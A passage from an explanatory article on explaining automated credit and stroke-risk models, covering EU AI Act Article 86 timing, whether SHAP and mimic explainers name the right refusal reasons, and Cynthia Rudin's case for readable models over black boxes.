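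Existing models may be exempt for longer. According to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the act covers high-risk systems already in service by the postponed date only if their design changes significantly afterward, and systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline. A private lender that keeps its current model may therefore not have to provide an explanation under Article 86 even in 2028, although the GDPR could still require one.

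### Do explainers find the right reasons?

In the credit tests from earlier sections, changing the features SHAP ranks highest moved the score. But a feature can move the score without being the one that took a particular applicant over the cutoff. The tests also didn't compare SHAP's rankings with the reasons a refusal letter should give.

Path-dependent tree values, the deep explainer and mimic models can each rank the wrong factor first, which is worrying for a lender that automates the letters explaining its decisions.

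A lender could test the reasons in its own letters with a version of Liu and Yang's design. It would first have to define a "main reason", because the main reason for a score can differ from the main reason for the decision. It would then build scoring models with known rules, apply its real cutoff and preprocessing, and count how often each explainer gives the right reasons.

### The case for readable models

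In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that lenders and hospitals should use readable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. She points out that an explanation that reproduced the black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and people may not know which ones. She also disputes the idea that readable models have to be less accurate, especially for tables of meaningful features. She thinks nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well.

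The stroke models support her point about accuracy, because the readable ones were at least as good as the others for both outcomes. The C statistic is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to one who didn't. It was 0.794 for the readable models (logistic regressions and explainable boosting machines), 0.792 for the boosted trees, and 0.789 and 0.791 for the neural networks.

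The flaw that Astra missed reversed one risk factor in a logistic regression, which is mathematically the same as flipping the sign of its coefficient. Anyone who could see the model's coefficients could find the error by looking for a known risk factor with the wrong sign.

One reply is that Rudin's argument about perfect copies applies more directly to mimic models than to SHAP, because a SHAP value summarizes one aspect of the model and can be correct without reproducing everything the model does. But the applicant may still mistake the value for a full account of the decision, so the risk that worries Rudin remains.

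A stronger reply is that many people can't choose the model. An auditor has to examine whatever the lender uses, and a lender may depend on a vendor's score. A readable model may also be much less accurate for images and text, where single pixels or words mean little. Readable models still need scrutiny. Astra reported more problems in the explainable boosting machines than in any other kind of model, because their curves contain many small steps.

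A lender building a new model from tabular data can test Rudin's claim by comparing a black box with a readable model trained on the same records. If the two perform about equally well, the lender can use the readable model and avoid most of the estimation errors described in this section. The lender would still have to choose a cutoff, a comparison group and a definition of the main reason.
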